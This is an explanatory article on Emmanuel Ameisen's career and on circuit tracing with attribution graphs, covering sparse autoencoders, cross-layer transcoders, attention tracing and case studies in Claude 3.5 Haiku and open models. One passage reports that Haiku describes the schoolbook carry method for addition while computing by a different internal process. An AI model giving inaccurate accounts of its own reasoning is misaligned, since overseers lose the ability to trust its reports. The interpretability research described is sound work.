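# Emmanuel Ameisen on circuit tracing and attribution graphs in language models

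## Ameisen's career and the problem of reading a neural network

Emmanuel Ameisen is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He works in interpretability, the field that tries to establish how a trained model turns input text into output text. His best-known work is *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* (March 2025), a team paper with Ameisen as first author. It sets out a method for following the steps that lead a model from a prompt to its next word. Anthropic published it alongside *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Jack Lindsey and a largely overlapping team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

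### Career

Ameisen came to interpretability from applied work. The TWIML podcast's profile, *Emmanuel Ameisen*, lists graduate degrees in artificial intelligence, computer engineering and management from three French schools, and early jobs as a data scientist at Zipcar and LocalMotion. He then ran the AI programme at Insight Data Science, where fellows built applied machine learning projects. According to his publisher, O'Reilly, he directed more than a hundred of these projects. At the payments company Stripe, he worked on fraud-detection models and on automating how the company trained and deployed its models. At Anthropic, he first worked on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to particular uses, and trained Claude to be better at programming and at using outside software tools.

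Ameisen explained his move into interpretability in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview recorded after the circuit-tracing paper came out. While fine-tuning production models, he had followed the field from the outside and found its papers fascinating and often beautiful. Eventually he was fascinated enough to want to do the work himself. He had also grown more excited about understanding the models as their abilities improved.

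He thinks an engineer can make this switch fairly easily. Much of the research uses open models that fit on a laptop, and a newcomer has far fewer concepts to learn than in, say, physics. He thinks most of the value lies in getting an experiment to run quickly and reading its result correctly, and that having the idea is often not the hard part.

### The advice in his essays and book

Before his work on circuit tracing, Ameisen wrote for people who build products with machine learning. He advised them to start with something simple, study its errors, and only then add complexity. His fullest worked example is in *How to solve 90% of NLP problems* (Ameisen, 2018), a guide to natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. The example uses more than 10,000 human-labelled tweets containing words like "ablaze" or "quarantine", and the task is to separate tweets about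 real disasters from jokes and film reviews that use the same words.

He first turns each tweet into a "bag of words", a list of about 20,000 numbers that count how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in the tweet. The list doesn't record word order. A logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, then classifies the tweets with 75.4% accuracy, compared with 57% for guessing "irrelevant" every time.

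He then examines the model's errors and weights. More of the errors are missed disasters than false alarms, which may or may not suit the people who would use the tool. The weights are more worrying. "Hiroshima" and "massacre" rightly count towards a disaster, but so do meaningless strings like "heyoo" and "x1392", which would not help on new tweets. Weighting words by their rarity raises accuracy only to 76.2%, but Ameisen considers this a real improvement because the model now relies on sensible words.

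He then replaces the word counts with vectors from Word2Vec, a tool that places words with similar meanings close together, and reaches 77.7%. The weights no longer belong to individual words, so he has to explain predictions indirectly, by deleting words from a tweet and watching how the prediction changes. Next, a small neural network that takes account of word order reaches 79.5%. The best model beats blind guessing by 22.5 points, and the crude first attempt had already achieved more than 18 of them.

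*Always start with a stupid model, no exceptions*, a companion essay from the same year, recommends beginning with a baseline, a model that gives reasonable results without much time or expertise. The online notes *3 - Baselines* list Ameisen's suggestions for various kinds of problem, including linear regression for predicting a continuous value and logistic regression for classifying structured data.

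His book *Building Machine Learning Powered Applications* (2020) applies the same caution to an earlier decision, whether to use machine learning at all. In the opening chapter, *From Product Goal to ML Framing*, he tells readers never to use it where a manageable set of fixed rules would work. Tax software, for instance, should follow the government's guidelines. For other problems, he advises comparing several ways of posing the problem, starting with the simplest, and checking what data exist. The book's running example is an editing tool that helps people write better questions. The ideal data would pair each question with an improved version, but a builder is more likely to find questions with upvotes, which are only a rough sign of quality.

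Ameisen does not connect this writing with his later research. On Latent Space, he joked that he would like to "unplug" the book. He thinks its advice holds up but is meant for someone who wants to ship a fraud classifier, and he described the research as very different.

### What is inside a language model

The contrast he draws there illustrates the technical problem. If a bank trains a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, to catch fraud, someone can read the finished tree and see that it flags, say, perfume purchases above $10,000. A large neural network, once trained, is a mass of numbers with no such readable rules. In another podcast interview, for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Ameisen described language models as "almost grown". Nobody writes the steps a model follows; training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model performs well on a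 large body of text. Running that training does not show the engineers how the model does it.

Researchers know the architecture of these language models, which is called a transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the contributions of all the layers so far.

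Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each token, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that determine how much to draw from each earlier token. This is how the vector at the end of "the capital of France is" can contain information about France. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

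The MLPs consist of neurons, simple units that each produce a single number from a weighted sum of their inputs. In models that process images, a neuron often stands for roughly one thing, and researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or to edges. Most neurons in language models are harder to interpret because they respond in several unrelated contexts.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Ameisen explained on Latent Space that an image model can manage with a modest number of curve detectors, each covering a slice of the circle, while a language model has to deal with colours, hours of the day, cities, and the streets in those cities. These concepts soon outnumber both the model's neurons and the dimensions of its residual stream.

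The solution is to let a concept correspond to a direction in the space of neuron activity instead of to a single neuron. Researchers call such a direction a feature when it stands for something a person can name, such as "basketball". Ameisen's example has two neurons and five concepts. The activity of two neurons is a point on a plane, and five directions fit on a plane like evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. They cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so full activity along one also registers at about 0.31 along the next. This interference is manageable if only a few concepts are active at any moment, and a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

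### Sparse autoencoders and "Scaling Monosemanticity"

If superposition is right, understanding a model requires finding the directions rather than examining neurons one by one. To find them, Anthropic and others adopted the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which Ameisen co-authored, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Eight months earlier, the group had shown that the method worked on a toy transformer with a single layer, but it was not known whether it would work on a large model.

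The autoencoder takes the vector x from one token position and computes an activity for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a set of learned weights, aᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

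Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over a great deal of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for that sparsity. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. People, or another language model, name the features afterwards by checking which passages of text activate them. In the O'Reilly interview, Ameisen compares this to showing someone basketball videos and watching which part of the brain lights up. The label can be tested by switching the feature off and seeing whether Claude stops talking about basketball.

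Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The features looked unlike neurons. In a random sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. That fits superposition, though Templeton and colleagues described the theory as useful in practice but not much tested.

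Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary English. To test whether the features affected Sonnet's behaviour, the team forced their activity up or down, and found good evidence that they did. With the bug feature forced up, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. With it forced down, Sonnet responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the bug. With the bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

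It is weaker evidence that the labels are exactly right. Anthropic publicly demonstrated the bridge feature as Golden Gate Claude, and Ameisen recalled on Latent Space that the team later came to see the feature as closer to awe at the bridge's beauty. The inventory was also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. They also had no direct measure of success, because they wanted features that people can understand and the quantity that training minimizes is only a proxy for that.

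An example that Ameisen designed and analysed with his colleague Joshua Batson shows the larger limitation. The prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Reaching the right answer, Sacramento, seems to require several steps, from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, from Los Angeles to California, and from California to its capital. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn and measured how far Sonnet's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five features that mattered most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the prompt asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features hardly did.

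Listing the most active features would have missed the Lakers and California features, which ranked only 70th and 97th by activity. The experiment identified plausible intermediate steps in a large commercial model, although the authors called the example somewhat cherry-picked and found that other prompts gave less interesting results.

But they measured only how features affected the final answer, not how features affected one another. The design ruled out the second kind of measurement because all the features came from a single depth in the model. The California feature was produced by earlier attention and MLP computations, which the autoencoder did not take apart. Ameisen likens findings of this kind to a brain scan, which yields a "bag of features" that were active while Claude was answering. The phrase plays on the bag of words, the representation he had used for the disaster tweets.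 As his 2018 essay points out, a bag of words represents "Alex eats plants" and "Plants eat Alex" identically. The list for the Bryant prompt similarly contains the Lakers, Los Angeles and California without showing which led to which.

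## How circuit tracing builds a graph, and where it fails

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out to recover the links between features that were missing from the Kobe Bryant experiment. They replaced the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute, then calculated how the substitute's features affect one another on a single prompt. They developed the method on a small 18-layer research model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

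### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the model's activations. Because the transcoder's features replace the MLP's computation, researchers can work out one feature's effect on another without tracing it through thousands of neurons.

The team used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At layer l, the CLT computes a list of feature activities aₗ from the residual stream xₗ:

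aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

Eₗ is a learned table of weights, the encoder. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The CLT then estimates the output of that layer's MLP by adding up the contributions of its features from every layer up to l:

ŷₗ = D(1→l) a₁ + D(2→l) a₂ + … + D(l→l) aₗ

Each D is a decoder, another learned table that turns the feature activities at one layer into a contribution to the MLP output at layer l.

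Training reduces the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the estimated and real MLP outputs, summed over all layers. The sparsity loss penalises active features, more so if their decoder weights are large. This penalty levels off as activity rises, so it is only slightly larger for a very active feature than for a moderately active one. Training therefore favours a CLT that uses a few strong features instead of many weak ones.

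The largest CLTs had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. The team estimated that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take roughly 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

The CLT's features write to many layers because transformers often repeat the same step across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. The CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the answer, Denmark, shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph doesn't show. If the original model also works that way, the CLT is reaching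 the right answer by a different mechanism.

The replacement model substitutes a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the original model's MLPs and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest CLT predicted the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team made this test harder by including only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Even allowing for that, the replacement model isn't a reliable copy, partly because a small error at one layer can grow through later layers.

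### Building a graph for one prompt

To get closer to the original model, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors (the numbers it uses to rescale each layer's input from the residual stream), and the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's estimate. In the replacement model, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values and add the differences as constants. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features carry out the same steps as the original model.

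Holding these quantities fixed makes the direct effects between features linear. If a source feature becomes twice as active, its direct contribution to a later feature doubles. The strength of the connection, or edge, from source s to target t is therefore

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activity, and the weight w(s→t) sums the contributions of every path from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention patterns. A target feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

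As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a feature has three incoming edges:

- 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0
- 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6
- 1.0 × (−0.3) = −0.3

If a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and a total input of 1.3, it is active at 1.3. If one source contributes 1.0 of that input, removing it would leave 0.3 and the feature would be inactive.

The attribution graph collects all these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely next tokens and the error nodes. An error node stands for the part of the model's activity that the CLT doesn't reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't trace where that activity came from.

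Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. Their algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. In matrix form, with A now standing for the table of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

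A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths of one length. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then drops the weakest of the remaining edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in five hundred. The result can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge similar features by hand into groups called supernodes.

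### The acronym example

One finished graph traces how the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a single token. The organisation is invented, so the model has to assemble the acronym from the words.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed into features that promote its initial in the right position, such as "say D_" for "Digital" and "say _A" for "Analytics". These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG" features and then to the output. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one also promote the answer. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The team suspects that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't trace.

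The researchers label each feature themselves, based on the passages that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The team grouped them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters in this example.

They then tested the graph by perturbing the original model. For each supernode, they set its features' activities to the negative of their original values and measured what changed. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the "say DA_" features, as expected from the graph.

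Some of this agreement is expected, because the team kept attention patterns fixed in these tests too, which makes a direct edge almost certain to pass. The tests are informative mainly about whether the effect continues along the path from "Digital" to "say D_", then to "say DA_" and the answer. For each supernode, the team also chose the range of layers where suppression had the largest effect on the output. Suppressing "say _A" barely changed the output at the standard strength and had a clear effect only at five times that strength. This may be partly because the supernode contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

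The graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence, has two parallel paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other from Jordan's name to features that promote basketball and count against football. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode strongly affected the answer but affected the other supernode much less, which supports the view that the paths are separate.

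### How closely the graphs match the model

The team measured a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. Most of the published case studies used Haiku, so their graphs rely on a less accurate approximation than those for the smaller model.

To check the links between features, the team took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and measured how much later features changed. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others, though individual links can be wrong.

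A stricter test compares how the original model and the corrected replacement model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). The differences then compound from layer to layer. The replacement model gets the size of the response more wrong than its direction, and larger CLTs do worse on size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause this, since the original model would rescale its activity after a disturbance and the replacement doesn't.

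A long chain of features in a graph is weaker evidence than a short one. The team treats graphs as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which the replacement model gets its results by the same steps as the original, and say they can't guarantee it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could reproduce the original model's activity perfectly on its training text and still have learned a different function, and the difference would show up only on unusual inputs.

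### What the graphs miss

The most serious gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. One test prompt asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces Haiku's answer, "B", back to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model picked that option over the other two, because this depends on where the model attends, and the method takes the attention pattern as given. The team found many such prompts and considered the graphs for them essentially useless. Most of their published examples are cases where attention isn't the interesting part.

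Error nodes can also leave much of a graph unexplained. The team gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, and the graph shows features related to refusal at the start of its reply. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show how those words led to the refusal. The CLT's training data probably included little text like this. This is a problem for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which often use strange text.

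A graph normally shows only active features, although inactive ones can matter just as much. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answered, a researcher needs to know that these features were off and what turned them off. The team found them by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, and an invented one, Michael Batkin. This works if the researcher already suspects what to look for, but searching without a suspicion is hard because there are tens of millions of inactive features.

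Making supernodes by hand is slow and leaves room for judgement, but it is hard to avoid because the CLT's features are often narrower than the concepts researchers care about. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs had even narrower features. Automatic clustering didn't produce adequate groups. The team did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, and left readers to judge whether the groupings were sensible.

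Finally, each graph covers one prompt. The CLT's weights between features are the same for every prompt, but they are hard to interpret because two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often the features are active together gave a more sensible list, but this tends to miss cases where one feature reliably switches another off, since the two are rarely active together.

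### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the attention problem. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which computes its own attention pattern. A head gives every pair of positions a score based on the residual stream at both, x at the position that is looking back and z at the earlier position:

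score = x · Wz

W is a fixed table of weights for that head. If x and z are each a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, with one feature from each position. Researchers can then list the pairs that raised or lowered the score most. The team also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, to identify which heads to examine.

On the World War II question, the important heads attended to option B because of "correct answer" features on its tokens. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The team tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. The results confirmed the main part of a mechanism that was only a guess in the first paper. The team still couldn't explain how the model marked 1945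 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

The method also helped with simple repetition. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the original graph only traced this to the earlier "Sally". The new analysis found heads that attend to names, particularly names of aunts and uncles. When the team kept these heads from matching on the "name of aunt/uncle" features at the earlier "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. The team had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, possibly because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

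When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads respond when the colour and the fruit match, and others respond when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The team had not expected this result. They found no clear evidence that Haiku works out the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question.

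Kamath and colleagues replaced the CLT with sparse autoencoders at every layer to separate the contributions of individual heads. With a CLT, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. Without the CLT, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the edges may apply only to the particular prompt. The method also explains a head's scores one pair of positions at a time, but the attention pattern depends on competition between all the positions, and researchers still have to find the important competitors by hand.

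### Are trained features necessary?

All this work assumes that a model's own neurons are too muddled to use directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can understand most neurons without training a substitute. He counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Neurons that seem muddled often turn out to detect natural extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" expanded during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

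Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with neurons, keeping only neuron activity above a chosen threshold. CLTs did better on every measure, including interpretability and how well the replacement matched the model, and per-layer transcoders also beat neurons by a wide margin. But Ameisen and colleagues also wrote that researchers could build graphs from neurons and still learn a lot. The rest of the method, from freezing attention to pruning and testing, doesn't require a CLT.

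Later experiments suggest that the comparison was fair to raw neurons but understated how well neurons perform once their output is corrected. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reproduced the poor result for neurons on Google's Gemma 3 4B. They then trained a single linear correction to the neurons' combined output. With this correction, the neuron-based model matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions. The two also found that many transcoder features in late layers are close copies of individual neurons.

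Transcoders were still better than neurons at capturing fine detail. When the researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature had the right phrase in its strongest example 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. Their graph comparisons used per-layer transcoders, so the results don't directly show how well cross-layer transcoders would do.

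Circuit tracing can also use neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Using a better method for scoring each neuron's importance, the researchers found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost completely. The neuron circuits were about as small and accurate as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, but the researchers did not compare them with CLTs on this task.

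It is less clear whether neurons give a simple enough picture of a whole model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 to 286,000 in the largest. Haiku's CLT used 235 features per token, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the models differ and the CLT doesn't come near a 2.9% standard of accuracy. But a graph with hundreds of thousands of active units per token would need heavy pruning before anyone could read it,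 even if every unit had a clear meaning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a statistical objection that applies to both neurons and trained features. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, have produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network to see whether an equally convincing explanation appears. Its examples don't include attribution graphs, but this check would suit them too.

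## What the graphs showed about facts, languages, arithmetic and rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so the cases below show that Haiku can work in these ways, but not how often it does.

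### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised it from a similar sentence in its training text.

On the graph's two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together these activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

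The team tested the graph by suppressing supernodes in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then replaced the middle step, Texas, with California. To find the features that represented California, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should have made little difference. For places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

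Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the swap on a larger scale in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They grouped features into supernodes automatically, then tried to replace each of the 50 US states with each of the others, for a total of 2,450 swaps. The model gave the new state's capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they changed random features.

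That is strong evidence that the feature labels are meaningful, but weaker evidence for the middle step, because the researchers counted the best result from seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and some of these boost the answer directly. The method also did much worse on some other facts, succeeding in only 19% of swaps when the prompt asked for a painter's first name.

### Opposites in three languages

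The team next asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs are very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, and separate features track the language and select the right word. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning, so some shared features influence the answer more in one language than in another.

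The researchers changed each part of the computation separately:

- **The operation.** They replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- **The word.** They replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, also from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
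- **The language.** They replaced the features that track the language, and Haiku gave the same answer in a different language.

Swapping in synonym features from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese, which would be unlikely if Haiku handled each language separately. But the swap took effect only at about four times the features' normal strength, far outside the model's usual range.

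To test how widely languages share features, the team compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more language-specific. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. The shared features for "large" still have stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output.

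The graphs didn't show how "small" becomes "large", because attention does that step. Kamath and colleagues later traced it in the French prompt to a limited group of attention heads. These heads respond to "opposite" features at the position where the model predicts the answer and to "adjective" features on the earlier word. When the team suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku began to predict words closer in meaning to "petit", such as "faible".

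### Adding 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On another path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum of about 92. The two paths combine to give 95.

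Ameisen and colleagues call the features for particular pairs "lookup-table" features, because they resemble entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs an intermediate step of this kind because a feature is active only if its total input passes a threshold. For the problem a + b, that total is

s(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

where u(a) is the contribution from the first number and v(b) the contribution from the second. It follows that

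s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose one feature could detect every sum of 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals on the left would be above the threshold. At least one total on the right would then have to be above it too, and the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. No feature can therefore detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers. The model can get around this by first detecting narrower combinations, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and then using a later feature that responds to any of them.

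The perturbation experiments suggest that the two paths are separate. Suppressing the last-digit features on either number shut down the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. With the "6" features suppressed, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the "9" features should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91, so this explanation of the exact digits fails.

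Haiku also uses these features when no sum is written out. The feature for 6 + 9 is active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku describes the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The team traced the answer Haiku had given in that conversation and found the same features as before. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process.

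### A rhyme chosen in advance

Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a couplet, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only when it reached the last word.

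The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for making a comparison. When the team suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku constructed the line differently and ended it with "habit". The team also suppressed both candidates and boosted a "green" feature at each token position in turn, but this affected the last word only at the line break.

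In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, for instance, it described shelves as "vibrant and green". The injections show that such features can control a line, but not that Haiku normally relies on them. The team found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the cross-layer transcoder missed the others or Haiku doesn't always plan.

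### Planning in open models

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues object that this evidence comes from a few examples in a closed model, so other researchers can't reproduce it. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Their method doesn't need a transcoder. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with, say, "sick", did the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and added the difference between the averages to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, the second line then matched the new sound about as often as it normally matched the original one.

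Maar and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the second line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete what was left. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning is present even in models with 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

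- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". If that representation causes the model to write "Austin" after "is", it meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because the model would write "is" whether or not it had represented "Austin".

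The two researchers studied five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models completed sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy rose with size across the three larger models, and the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

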